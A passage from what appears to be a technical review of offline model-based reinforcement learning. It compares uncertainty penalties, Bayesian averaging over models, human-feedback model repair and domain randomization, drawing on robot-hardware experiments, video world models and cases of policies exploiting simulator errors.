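where the average weights each model m by its probability given the log. Guo and colleagues also used a belief over models, but they biased it towards unfavourable ones. NEUBAY leaves the belief as it is, so its objective is neither pessimistic nor optimistic.

A robot in this setting can observe its joints but not which of the plausible models describes its world. Its past states, actions and rewards give it evidence about which one does, so the best policy depends on that history, as in the bandit, even though the current state would be enough if the dynamics were known.

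The algorithm follows MBPO with several changes:

1. Train 100 networks on the log, where MBPO used seven.
2. Pick a logged state, together with everything that happened in that run up to that point.
3. Pick one network at random and use it for the whole rollout. MBPO picks a new one at each step, which would leave the policy no single world to learn about.
4. Continue until the robot falls, the episode reaches its time limit, or the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the log.
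5. Train a Q-network and a policy, each with a recurrent network that summarizes the history, on imagined and logged transitions in a proportion set by κ.

NEUBAY stops a rollout at the same threshold as MOReL with its largest β, but it adds no penalty for stopping.

### Why long rollouts reduce overestimation

Without a penalty, nothing in the rewards discourages the policy from states whose values are too high. Ni and colleagues rely on rollout length instead. After H imagined steps, the training target for the first state is in effect

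r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H Q(final state and action).

The last term is the most likely to be inflated, because the final state may be an edge-of-reach state whose value the network never learned. The factor γ^H shrinks any error in it. At γ = 0.99, a final estimate that is 100 too high raises the first target by 95 when H is 5, 53 when H is 64, 8 when H is 256 and 0.6 when H is 512.

Their analysis extends a result by Sims and colleagues. If each update along the rollout leaves an error of at most δ, and the final estimate is wrong by ε, the error in the first state's value is at most

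δ · (1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1)) + γ^H ε.

Longer rollouts increase the first term and reduce the second. With δ = 0.1, the first term is 0.5 for 5 steps and 10 for 512. The formula measures the error relative to the policy's value in the learned model, so any error in the model itself is additional. It also assumes a separate table entry for each state, so it omits the feedback between similar states that can occur in a neural network.

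Ni and colleagues tested the effect of rollout length by reducing the stopping threshold from the largest disagreement in the log to lower percentiles. The scores are averages over the 12 D4RL logs and nine logs from NeoRL, a benchmark with the same three robots but less varied behaviour in its logs.

| Stop when disagreement passes | D4RL | NeoRL |
|---|---|---|
| The largest value in the log | 80.1 | 64.7 |
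| The 99.9th percentile | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| The 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| The 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 |

The strictest threshold, the 90th percentile, gives the worst policy. If imagined steps resembled logged ones, one in ten would exceed this threshold, and rollouts would last about ten steps on average. With it, scores fell to 5 or below on 16 datasets, and the Q-values in these failures were far above the policies' actual returns. At the loosest threshold, in 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th-percentile rollout lasted 64 to 512 steps and the longest lasted 256 to 1,000.

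Rollouts of this length would usually be useless because errors compound. NEUBAY addresses this with layer normalization, which rescales the features inside each network to a fixed length. This limits how far one prediction can move the state, so the distance from the starting state grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert log, predictions stayed bounded with layer normalization but diverged towards enormous values after about ten steps without it. The disagreement threshold is meant to catch predictions that are bounded but still wrong.

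Pessimism can also work with long rollouts. ADM-v2, a 2026 method from Ni and colleagues, runs imagined episodes to their full length and subtracts an uncertainty penalty. Its longest rollouts helped most with a strong penalty and could do harm with a light one.

### Where NEUBAY wins and loses

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets, including the AntMaze tasks and the Adroit tasks, in which a simulated robot hand manipulates objects. They describe it as competitive with the leading conservative methods. It set a new best mean score on seven datasets, three by a statistically significant margin. But on every benchmark, its average is below that of the best conservative model-based method.

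| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY's results depend strongly on the data. It was among the best methods on five of 11 low-quality datasets, such as those from random policies. It was also among the best on five of seven medium-quality datasets with moderately varied behaviour, and never failed badly on that group. On medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage, it was among the best on only three of 15. One of these was Hopper's medium dataset, where NEUBAY scored 54.2 and the best competitor scored 110.8.

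A second experiment added a reward penalty back to NEUBAY. Ni and colleagues divided the disagreement by its average over the logged data, so that a given λ means roughly the same thing on every dataset. The Adroit and AntMaze rows exclude tasks where scores were zero.

| Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
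| NeoRL | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

No single positive λ improves the average by more than a fraction of a point, and large values lower it substantially. The comparison somewhat favours λ = 0, because κ and the learning rate stayed at the values that worked best without a penalty. A larger κ is also a mild form of caution, since it keeps training closer to the real data.

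A penalty produced large gains on some logs that aren't apparent from the averages. It raised Hopper's medium score from 54.2 to 105.8 and its random score from 24.5 to 48.2, with a different λ for each. These two changes alone would lift NEUBAY's D4RL average from 80.1 to about 86, above VIPO's 83.6. The best amount of pessimism on these benchmarks is therefore often zero, but not always, and the researchers could find out when a penalty helped only by testing in the simulator.

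Based on the bandit, NEUBAY should gain from using its history, and Ni and colleagues tested this by training a version that uses only the current state. It averaged 75.8 on D4RL, about 4 points lower than the full version, but 66.8 on NeoRL, about 2 points higher. On AntMaze it nearly failed, scoring 1.3 against 43.2. Adapting during the test therefore accounts for little of the score on the walking and running robots, and shortening the rollouts lowered scores far more than removing the history did.

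### Sampling models and staying near the data

PSPO, the method that Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, introduce, also drops the uncertainty penalty and draws its rollouts from a distribution over models. It trains ten dynamics models on the log and keeps updating the weight of each one. For a batch of states and actions, it computes how far the Q-network's estimate lies from the target that model T implies:

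F(T) = average of [ Q(s,a) − (r + γ · E_T[V(s′)]) ]².

Each model's weight is proportional to exp(−βF(T)). If three models have F values of 0, 1 and 2 and β is 1, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. PSPO then samples models with these probabilities to generate rollouts, so models that better fit the current value estimates generate more of the training data.

F measures a model's agreement with the Q-network, which may be wrong. It contains no recorded next states, so a model does not gain weight by predicting recorded outcomes well, as it would in ordinary Bayesian updating. If the network overrates a steep lean, the models that predict a soft landing agree with it best and gain weight, which could reinforce the error. The weights are also often very uneven. With β = 1, the effective number of models on nine logs ranged from 1.3 to 7.5 out of ten, and on HalfCheetah it never exceeded 2.

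PSPO also limits the damage by penalising departures from logged behaviour. It subtracts α times the KL divergence between the policy and the behaviour policy that recorded the log. Lin and colleagues call the method "pessimism-free" because it has no uncertainty penalty and its predicted returns stay above the true ones. But the KL penalty is also conservative, and the method needed it in their experiments, where removing it lowered scores by 5% to 79%, depending on the log. Giving all ten models equal weight lowered scores by 2% to 68%.

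PSPO averaged 91.2 over 18 D4RL logs, with four training runs on each, and had the highest score on 13 of them. PMDB, the method of Guo and colleagues, averaged 88.2. Lin and colleagues report p ≈ 0.029 for the difference, which matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.06. On the 12 logs that most papers use, PSPO averages 84.0, about the same as the 83.6 reported for VIPO, which Lin and colleagues leave out of their comparison. They also report that PSPO had higher and steadier returns than rival methods on a simulated currency-trading task, where prices move at random and 80% of the logged actions are to hold.

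Staying near the data clearly helped on Hopper's medium log, where PSPO scored 108.5 and NEUBAY 54.2. It was a drawback on the three random logs, where PSPO was never the best method, possibly because a random policy is a poor one to stay close to. On Walker2d's random log, PSPO scored 22.1 and NEUBAY 34.1.

### Repairing the model with human judgements

Penalties, cutoffs and averaging all take the learned model as fixed. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes correcting it by asking people to compare imagined transitions and training the dynamics model on their answers. A person can see that a robot has passed through a wall without knowing how to control the robot.

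The method borrows its mathematics from reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the labels train the dynamics model instead of a reward model. Let ℓ(σ) be the log-probability that the model gives to a short imagined segment σ. The model's implied probability that a person finds σ more realistic than σ′ is

1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ′) − ℓ(σ))).

Suppose a maze model assigns a log-probability of −1 to stepping through a wall and −3 to stopping at it. These values imply only a 12% chance that a person would call the stop more realistic. When a person does, training raises the probability of stopping and lowers that of passing through. If the log-probabilities become −1 for stopping and −5 for passing through, the implied chance rises to 98%. The question has to be about realism, because someone asked which run is better at the task might prefer the shortcut through the wall, and training on that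 answer would reward the exploitation.

Each comparison carries little information. When training from scratch, the approach needed about a million labels to match the accuracy a model reached with 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a model already trained on a log and requests comparisons where an ensemble disagrees most. On mazes, with 1,600 labels, the share of transitions predicted correctly changed as follows.

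| Maze size | Before | Labels spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the pretrained model, whereas evenly spread questions made it worse. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that training on examples from regions the model already predicted well can overwrite correct predictions.

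A program labeled each transition by comparing it with the true one, so the experiments show what error-free labels could achieve, whereas human labels would contain mistakes. The main experiments measure prediction error, not whether a policy trained in the repaired model does better. The theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which the same three researchers co-wrote, implies that a model with 97% accuracy can still misrank policies.

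The approach is also better suited to coarse violations that anyone can see, which are what Bhamidipaty and colleagues target. A person would struggle to judge whether a hopping robot's joint speeds are right a hundredth of a second after landing, yet small errors in them determine whether it falls. RENEW is unlikely to find errors that all the networks share, because it searches where they disagree.

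### Exploring with one policy and deploying another

When some new data can be collected, a policy that avoids uncertain states gathers experience only where the model is already good, so the model never improves elsewhere. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in imitation learning, where a policy learns from expert demonstrations and a limited amount of real practice. Its method, RECON, trains two policies in one learned model.

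The main policy earns a reward for resembling the expert and pays a penalty for uncertainty, much as in MOPO. The explorer earns the same imitation reward plus a bonus of

10 · U(s,a) · G,

where U is the ensemble's disagreement and G, between 0 and 1, estimates whether the main policy could recover from where the explorer ends up. To compute G, the algorithm runs the main policy forward for five steps in the model and checks whether its behaviour looks normal again. An uncertain state near the expert's path earns a large bonus, and one from which the robot can't return earns almost none.

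In a 500-step practice episode, the explorer acts for 150 steps, in bursts of ten, and the main policy acts for the rest. Data from both trains the shared model. Only the main policy is deployed, so the explorer takes risks only during training.

Chen and colleagues compared RECON with CMIL, an earlier method with the same cautious deployed policy but no explorer, on eight simulated tasks with three training runs each. RECON did better on six tasks, tied on one and did worse on one. The success rate rose from 41% with CMIL to 100% with RECON on a maze task, and from 30% to 70% on closing a tap, but most of the other differences were small. When they delayed the robot's actions, a disturbance absent from training, RECON did better on seven tasks and tied on the eighth. Removing G from the bonus made later performance worse, most clearly on the maze and on a running task, so exploring for novelty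 alone produced less useful data.

RECON needs practice in the real environment, so it can't help an engineer who has only logged data. But it shows that a deployed policy can be pessimistic without limiting the data that trains the model. Its weakness is that G comes from the learned model, which is least reliable in the uncertain states the explorer seeks out.

### What pessimism still offers

The bandit agent can experiment because a bad pull loses only one reward and leaves 99 more pulls. Suppose instead that the hopping robot can keep its upright gait, which earns 100 in every model, or try a steep lean. Of 100 networks, 90 predict that the lean earns 120, and ten predict an immediate fall that earns nothing. The lean averages 108, so an agent trained on the average chooses it. If the ensemble's proportions are right, one robot in ten falls on its first attempt. Memory can't prevent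 this, because the robot has no evidence that the lean is unsafe until it falls. An agent that plans against the worst plausible model keeps the upright gait.

Ni and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend NEUBAY for settings where the policy can adapt during use, and say that users can restore uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

The benchmark average also does not show how much results vary between training runs. On Walker2d's medium log, NEUBAY scored 106.4 with a standard deviation of 23.0, and VIPO scored 93.1 with a standard deviation of 1.8. One standard deviation below the mean, NEUBAY is at 83 and VIPO at 91. On the medium-replay log for the same robot, NEUBAY scored 99.3 with a standard deviation of 19.3, and VIPO scored 98.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If a single policy will be deployed without testing, VIPO is the safer choice on both logs.

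Caution also makes sense when the data is high quality. If an expert recorded the log, most untried actions are worse than the recorded ones, so trying them does more harm than good. The NEUBAY experiments barely test this case, since Ni and colleagues class none of their 33 datasets as high quality. PSPO's experiments include three logs from expert policies, and more conservative methods beat it on two of them. PMDB scored 115.9 on Walker2d's expert log against PSPO's 109.8, and EPQ, a conservative method without a dynamics model, scored 107.2 on HalfCheetah's against 93.3. On all three logs, removing PSPO's penalty for leaving the logged behaviour lowered its score, by between 20% and 79%.

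A supporter of averaging can answer that the reward should account for the damage a fall does. If a fall in the earlier example scores −200, the lean averages 88 and the agent keeps the upright gait without any penalty for uncertainty. This works when the engineer can put a number on the damage and the ensemble gives the fall roughly the right probability. If only one network in 100 predicts the fall, the lean averages about 117 and the agent chooses it again. If no network predicts the fall, a penalty on disagreement won't stop the robot either.

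## Uncertainty penalties on robots

Ni and colleagues advise restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical, as it usually is with physical robots. The benchmark scores are weak evidence about physical robots because the D4RL and NeoRL robots exist only in simulators that supply their exact state. A real robot has noisy sensors, can't observe conditions such as the floor's grip, and may break if it falls.

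The most detailed hardware test of a penalty like MOPO's comes from Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) at ETH Zurich. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, they trained walking policies entirely inside a learned model and then ran them on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The revised paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, also covers a humanoid, the Unitree G1, and gives hardware scores for several mixtures of data.

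### A recurrent model with five heads

The learned model extends one that Li, Krause and Hutter introduced in *Robotic World Model* (2025). Its core is a gated recurrent unit, a network that keeps a running memory of its inputs. For ANYmal D, each observation has 45 numbers: the body's linear and angular velocity, the direction of gravity, and the position, velocity and torque of 12 joints. The network takes in 32 steps of observations and actions before it predicts anything. At 50 steps per second, that is 0.64 seconds of history, from which the network can infer conditions that no single observation reveals.

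In training, the model predicts eight steps in a row from its own output, and the loss averages the errors over all eight. It therefore learns to predict from slightly wrong inputs, as it must in a rollout.

To estimate uncertainty, Li, Krause and Hutter gave the network five output heads, small networks that all take the same memory as input. Each head predicts a mean and a variance for the next observation. The average of the five means is the predicted observation, and the variance among them is u. This takes much less computation than training several complete models, as MOPO does, but u can't reveal a mistake that is already in the shared memory. Zhai and colleagues' reward models, which also shared one large network, had a similar problem.

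To test the uncertainty estimate u, Li and colleagues gave the model 32 recorded steps from ANYmal D and had it predict the following steps from its own outputs. The prediction error grew during the rollout, and u followed it closely, while the heads' own predicted variances stayed low. This is encouraging, but the test is not severe, because error and u both tend to rise with time and could move together even if u were poor at separating good predictions from bad ones at the same step. The model had also learned from runs of a velocity-tracking policy, so runs of that kind resemble its training data. Lu and colleagues' HalfCheetah results suggest that uncertainty estimates can get worse on policies that exploit the model.

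### Policy training over 100-step rollouts

The policy trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each iteration, PPO runs the current policy to collect a batch of steps, makes a limited change to the policy so that actions that did better than expected become more likely, and discards the batch. Each batch comes from 4,096 imagined robots, which start from logged observations and walk for 100 steps, or two seconds. That is about 410,000 imagined steps per iteration and about a billion over the maximum of 2,500 iterations, equivalent to nearly eight months of walking.

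Li and colleagues replaced MOPO's soft actor-critic with PPO because engineers who train legged robots find it more reliable. They say researchers still don't fully understand why. But PPO needs long rollouts, which give the policy more room to exploit the model's errors. The original robotic world model had no uncertainty estimate and relied on new experience during training to correct the model's errors. The offline version instead subtracts an uncertainty penalty, λu, from every imagined reward.

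### The λ sweep

Most of the reward is for following a commanded velocity, with up to 1.0 per step for moving at the right speed and up to 0.5 for turning at the right rate. Collisions, tilting, high torque and similar faults reduce it. Li and colleagues trained policies with different values of λ and compared their reward in the learned model with their behaviour in testing.

| λ | In the learned model | In testing |
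|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | high reward | unstable gait, collisions or no walking at all |
| 1.0 | reward rises steadily while u stays under control | working locomotion |
| 2.0 or more | policy confined to states with low u | robot stands still or makes small, ineffective movements |

An invented example shows how one penalty can produce all three results. Suppose the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second. A faulty gait whose reward the model overestimates has a predicted reward of 1.5 and u = 0.9. A sound gait has a predicted reward of 1.2 and u = 0.45. Standing still earns almost nothing for speed but the full 0.5 for matching the commanded turning rate of zero, and has u = 0.05. The penalized rewards are as follows.

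| λ | Faulty gait | Sound gait | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 1.11 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 2.0 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The sound gait wins only when λ is between about 0.67 and 1.75. If u were 0.6 for the faulty gait instead of 0.9, no λ would select the sound gait, because as λ rose, standing still would outscore the faulty gait before the sound gait did. A usable λ exists only if the uncertainty estimate separates bad predictions from good ones clearly enough.

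Li and colleagues call the test environment in this sweep "*real* dynamics" but do not say that it was hardware, and it may well have been the physics simulator. The revised paper describes a separate test on the physical robots with λ at 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0, and the outcomes match the table. It presents these outcomes in descriptions and pictures, with no count of falls, so the hardware evidence about λ is qualitative.

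λ = 1.0 worked on both ANYmal D and the G1, which is encouraging because the G1's model predicts 96 numbers and ANYmal D's predicts 45. But the working value lies in a fairly narrow range, and the researchers found it by running the policies. If an engineer did the same on hardware, the robot would stumble or hit something each time the value was too low.

### Tests in a simulator

A wider comparison used a physics simulator as the true environment. Its three tasks were reaching with a Franka arm and following velocity commands with ANYmal D and the G1. Each task had four logs, one each from random, partly trained and fully trained policies, and one from a mixture of training stages.

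Comparing the method with the same PPO training without a penalty comes closest to isolating the penalty's effect. On the arm, leaving out the penalty did little harm when the log covered the task well. On the walking robots, the unpenalized policies collided and fell. MOPO, which used the same learned model and a penalty but replaced PPO with soft actor-critic, was competitive on the arm but much weaker at walking. The penalty was therefore necessary but not sufficient for walking in these tests. The mixed logs gave the best policies, though those from the expert logs were about as good.

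### An hour of walking without a fall

Li and colleagues collected the real data with little human help. ANYmal D followed randomly drawn velocity commands inside a virtual rectangle. Before each command, a program predicted where the robot would end up and drew a new command if that position was outside the rectangle. The first version of the paper reports about one hour of data at 50 steps per second, or 180,000 transitions, which the revised version rounds to 200,000. The policy controlling the robot was already an expert, and the log contains no falls or collisions.

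The hardware scores come from training runs on a million transitions each, with a varying number of them real. The simulated transitions came from the training history of a velocity-tracking policy trained in a heavily randomized simulator.

| Training data or policy | Score on the real ANYmal D |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 simulated | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| 800,000 simulated, 200,000 real | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| 600,000 simulated, 400,000 real | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
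| 400,000 simulated, 600,000 real | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
| The policy that collected the data | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| PPO trained directly in a tuned simulator | 0.88 ± 0.01 |

The best offline policy clearly beat the policy that collected its data, but it beat ordinary simulator training by only about one standard deviation. Four-fifths of its data came from a physics simulator, so the result is better evidence for combining simulated and real logs than for doing without a simulator, the approach promised in the first version's subtitle. The last two mixtures would need more than two and more than three hours of walking, respectively, but the appendix describes only one hour.

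Scores dropped when real data made up more than a fifth of the total. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of failures in the data. Simulated robots fall often while they learn, and the model learns from those falls what a stumble leads to. Without them, all five heads may make the same wrong prediction that a stumbling robot recovers. However, the first version of the paper reports reasonable performance from real data alone. Li and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of expert data, since the model then has to be accurate only around normal walking.

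They describe their work as, to their knowledge, the first successful deployment of offline model-based reinforcement learning on physical hardware. *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (2023) had already trained a world model on logged data from a real robot, but it then improved the model with new experience. The claim to be first therefore depends on collecting no new experience after the offline training.

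### Policies trained inside video models

A walking robot's state fits into a short list of numbers, but a robot arm that works from camera images needs a model that predicts images. In 2026, several groups trained policies inside large video generators adapted to predict the next frames from recent frames and the robot's next actions. The policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. They first learn to imitate human demonstrations, and reinforcement learning in the video model is meant to improve them further.

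Policies can exploit these models too. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that generates video of a successful grasp when the real gripper fails under the same policy. The paper uses "hallucination" for systematic mismatches of this kind.

Neither their method nor the two closely related ones below subtracts an uncertainty penalty. A likely reason is the computation required, since WoVR's generator has about 5 billion parameters and an ensemble would need several such models. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related method that comes closest to a penalty by giving less weight to rewards from hallucinated rollouts. The main defence is to keep the model accurate in the states the policy visits.

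One way to do this is to train the model on the policy's own failures. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) first trained its generator on a large public collection of robot recordings, nearly all of them successful. A model trained on few failures predicts them poorly, so WMPO then fine-tuned the generator on real trials of the starting policy, 128 of them in the hardware experiment. WoVR repeats this step once during training. In its simulated experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained the video model on 1,500 trials, improved the policy inside it, ran the improved policy for 1,000 more trials and retrained the model on those. Online MBPO makes a similar correction more often, every 1,000 steps. Because WoVR collects new trials during training, it is not strictly an offline method.

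Policies can also exploit errors in the reward. In all three methods, a separate network classifies each generated video as a success or failure. The algorithm runs a group of imagined trials from the same starting image and weights each trial by comparing its result with the group's average. If two of eight trials succeed, each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Zhu and colleagues trained their success detector on real trials and report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.95. They say that this mitigates reward hacking, and it plausibly does, but it can't detect exploitation of the dynamics. If the generator shows a peg sliding into a hole that the real peg would miss, even a perfect detector will count a success. They also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, partly to encourage new behaviour.

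The groups made opposite choices about rollout length. Zhu and colleagues generate whole trials, hundreds of frames long, because they found it hard to define accurate rewards for short clips. They add mild noise to the input frames during training to make the generator more robust to its own errors. Jiang and colleagues apply MBPO's idea of branching from recorded states to video. They start some rollouts from recorded frames close to the critical moment of the task, especially where the current policy tends to fail, so that errors have less time to build up.

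For long tasks, WoVR+ divides the work into stages. If a policy completes each stage of a four-stage task 70% of the time, only 34% of full rollouts reach the last stage, and they do so after three stages of generated video. WoVR+ instead starts a quarter of its rollouts at each stage, using recorded states from the beginning of that stage, and rewards only the completion of that stage.

It also changes how the policy explores. The policy outputs a chunk of consecutive joint positions, and adding independent noise to each makes the arm jitter, which degrades the video model's predictions. Zhou and colleagues instead add the same random offset to the whole chunk, which varies each position just as much but keeps the motion smooth. Exploration still takes the model outside its training data. A measure of visual difference between predicted and true head-camera frames was 0.148 on held-out demonstrations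 and 0.206 on actions with exploration noise, though the two tests did not use the same set of trajectories.

The table gives success rates on real robots before and after training in the video model.

| Method and test | Imitation only | After training |
|---|---|---|
| WMPO, fitting a square onto a stick with 5 mm clearance | 53% | 70% |
| WoVR, three tasks on a Franka arm | 51.1% | 80.0% |
| WoVR, three tasks on an AgileX Piper arm | 15.5% | 28.9% |
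| WoVR, the same Piper tasks from a stronger starting policy | 34.4% | 56.7% |
| WoVR+, packaging a phone in four stages | 30% | 75% |

Zhou and colleagues also report an average improvement of 16.7%, apparently in percentage points, over six real tasks.

In 30 trials per policy, WMPO raised the number of successes from 16 to 21, a difference that chance could easily produce. DPO, which learns from the same real trials without a video model, succeeded in 18. Jiang and colleagues ran 30 trials on each task, or 90 for each average, and the 29-point gain on the Franka arm is far too large to be luck. On the same robots, the policies they trained with WMPO reached 64.5% on the Franka arm and 18.9% on the Piper, where the gain over imitation was only 3.4 points. They attribute the small gain on the Piper, a noisier machine, to hallucination. These comparisons are between complete systems, and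 WoVR differs from WMPO in both its generator and its rollouts, so the hardware results don't show how much of the gain comes from preventing exploitation and how much from better video. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no bound on how far a policy trained in their model may fall short in the real environment.

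## Learned pessimism compared with cautious settings in physics engines

Engineers usually train the controllers of walking robots in a physics engine, not in a model learned from data. A physics engine, such as MuJoCo or Isaac Sim, computes how bodies move and collide, using equations written by people and measured or guessed values for mass, friction and motor strength. It is an imperfect model of the real robot, so a policy can exploit it too. The theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies to both written and learned models, as long as the sets of states and actions are finite. Engineers have their own defences, most of which make the simulated task harder than they expect the real one to be.

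### Policies that exploit physics engines

Early cases of simulator exploitation came from evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy, vary and select candidate designs according to a score. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that swam and walked. He warned that evolution would exploit any bug that leaked energy into the simulation, even a rounding error. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field. One of its four categories, "unintended debugging", covers cases where evolution exploited bugs the researchers had not known about. The organisers picked the best of 90 submissions, so the collection shows that such exploits recur but cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

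A physics engine can add energy to a simulated system through the way it steps time forward. The simplest scheme, explicit Euler integration, updates a body's position with its current velocity and its velocity with the current force. For a frictionless spring that oscillates at ω radians per second, each step of length h multiplies the total energy by 1 + (ωh)², whereas a real spring's energy would stay constant. With ω = 50 and steps of 2 milliseconds, the energy grows by 1% per step and reaches about 145 times its initial value after one second. With steps of half a millisecond, it reaches 3.5 times its initial value. A simulated creature that twitches a stiff joint could turn this added energy into speed. Modern engines mostly use schemes that avoid this gain, but contacts are still hard to compute accurately because they switch on and off within a single step.

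The best-known case from reinforcement learning involved no such numerical error. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The agents could move, grab and lock boxes and ramps, and their main reward depended only on whether the seekers could see a hider. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies, but after 380 million episodes the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, and ride it to the shelter.

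Unlike a person, the agents could move a box by standing on it and pulling, because their move action applied a force to their own bodies whether or not they were touching the ground, and grabbing the box tied it to the body. The exploit came from how the designers had defined the move action, so more accurate physics would not have removed it. OpenAI's blog post on the experiment also shows hiders exploiting the contact physics to push ramps out of the play area.

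### Settings that engineers choose by hand

Once engineers have seen a policy cheat, or expect it to, they change the simulation or the reward. The usual changes are as follows.

| Setting | What it discourages | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller timestep | gaining energy from integration errors | more computation per simulated second |
| Stricter contact solving | pressing a foot into the floor so that the engine throws it out | more computation |
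| Friction below the measured value | gaits that need a perfect grip | slower turning and braking |
| Torque and speed limits below the motors' rating | motions that real motors can't deliver | less speed and carrying capacity |
| Penalties on torque and on sudden changes of action | vibration and violent movement | less agility |

A smaller timestep and a stricter contact solver bring the simulation closer to the solution of its equations, but they can't correct errors in those equations or add missing ones. The other changes in the table are a form of pessimism, since the engineer deliberately makes the robot weaker or the floor more slippery than the best estimate.

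Engineers also use cautious settings inside learned models. When Li and colleagues trained ANYmal D in a learned model, they subtracted the uncertainty penalty from a reward that already had ten hand-weighted terms. One of those terms subtracts 0.000025 times the sum of the squared joint torques. With all 12 joints at 20 newton-metres (N·m), it reduces the reward by 0.12 per step. At 40 N·m the reduction is 0.48, nearly half of the 1.0 that the robot can earn for moving at the commanded speed. For given torques, this penalty is the same however accurate the model's prediction is at that step.

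Knowing the robot better can make some of these terms unnecessary. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) describes a method that fits the simulator's parameters to the real robot as a whole. The reward then needs only four terms, for velocity tracking, energy, collisions and foot touchdown speed.

### Why an engine gives no disagreement signal

An ordinary physics engine, unlike an ensemble of learned models, is one program with one set of parameters. It always computes the same next state from a given state and action, whether the engineer measured the floor's friction or guessed it. Its predictions have zero spread everywhere, so a penalty like MOPO's would do nothing, as Sims and colleagues found when they replaced the learned model with the true dynamics.

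Domain randomization produces versions of the engine whose predictions can differ. At the start of each training run, the program randomly draws the robot's mass, the floor's friction and other parameters from ranges the engineer has chosen. Suppose three versions of the engine have friction coefficients of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and treat the foot as a sliding block. If the foot pushes sideways with 0.3 times the load it carries, it grips in all three versions, which predict the same next state. If it pushes with 0.6 times the load, it slides in the first version, accelerating at about 2 m/s², and grips in the others. The standard deviation of the three accelerations is then 0.9 m/s². An engineer could subtract a multiple of this from the reward, as MOPO does with its uncertainty estimate u.

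Randomized training usually omits that calculation. A gait that pushes too hard has a lower average return because it gets less reward in the runs where the foot slides. A trick that works at only one value of friction stops being useful, much as fireball tricks did when Ha and Schmidhuber raised the temperature of their learned version of Doom.

Unlike the spread of an ensemble, the spread between versions of an engine measures how sensitive the outcome is to the parameters the engineer varied, over the ranges the engineer picked. *H2O+* (2023) lists the need to specify these parameters by hand as a drawback of the method. More recorded steps would not shrink the spread unless someone used them to narrow the ranges. If nobody varies the delay between a command and the motor's response, every version uses the same delay, whether or not it is correct.

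Randomization did not remove a flaw in the hide-and-seek environment. Baker and colleagues varied the numbers of agents and boxes, the box shapes, and the room layouts, but every version had the same move action, so box surfing worked in all of them.

### Training on the worst simulators

Ordinary randomization maximizes the average return over the simulators, so a policy can score well even if it fails badly in a few of them. Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced EPOpt in 2016 to train on the bad cases. In each iteration, it runs the policy in many randomly drawn simulators, ranks the runs by return, and updates the policy only on the worst share ε of them.

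For example, suppose a fast gait has a return of 120 in nine out of ten simulators and 10 in the tenth, where the floor is slippery, while a careful gait has a return of 95 in all ten. The fast gait has the higher average, 109. With ε = 10%, only the worst run counts, and the careful gait scores higher, 95 against 10. With ε = 50%, the fast gait's worst five runs average 98, which again puts it ahead. So ε sets the degree of pessimism, as λ does for a reward penalty. Because runs are ranked by return, an unlucky run in an easy simulator also counts as a bad case.

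Rajeswaran and colleagues tested EPOpt on simulated robots, including Hopper. Policies trained at a single torso mass often failed at other masses, while the EPOpt policy kept working over a wide range. EPOpt resembles planning against the worst plausible model, except that an engineer chooses the set of plausible models instead of it being learned from logged data. The method can later narrow that set by using a few runs in the target environment to give more weight to the simulators that match those runs.

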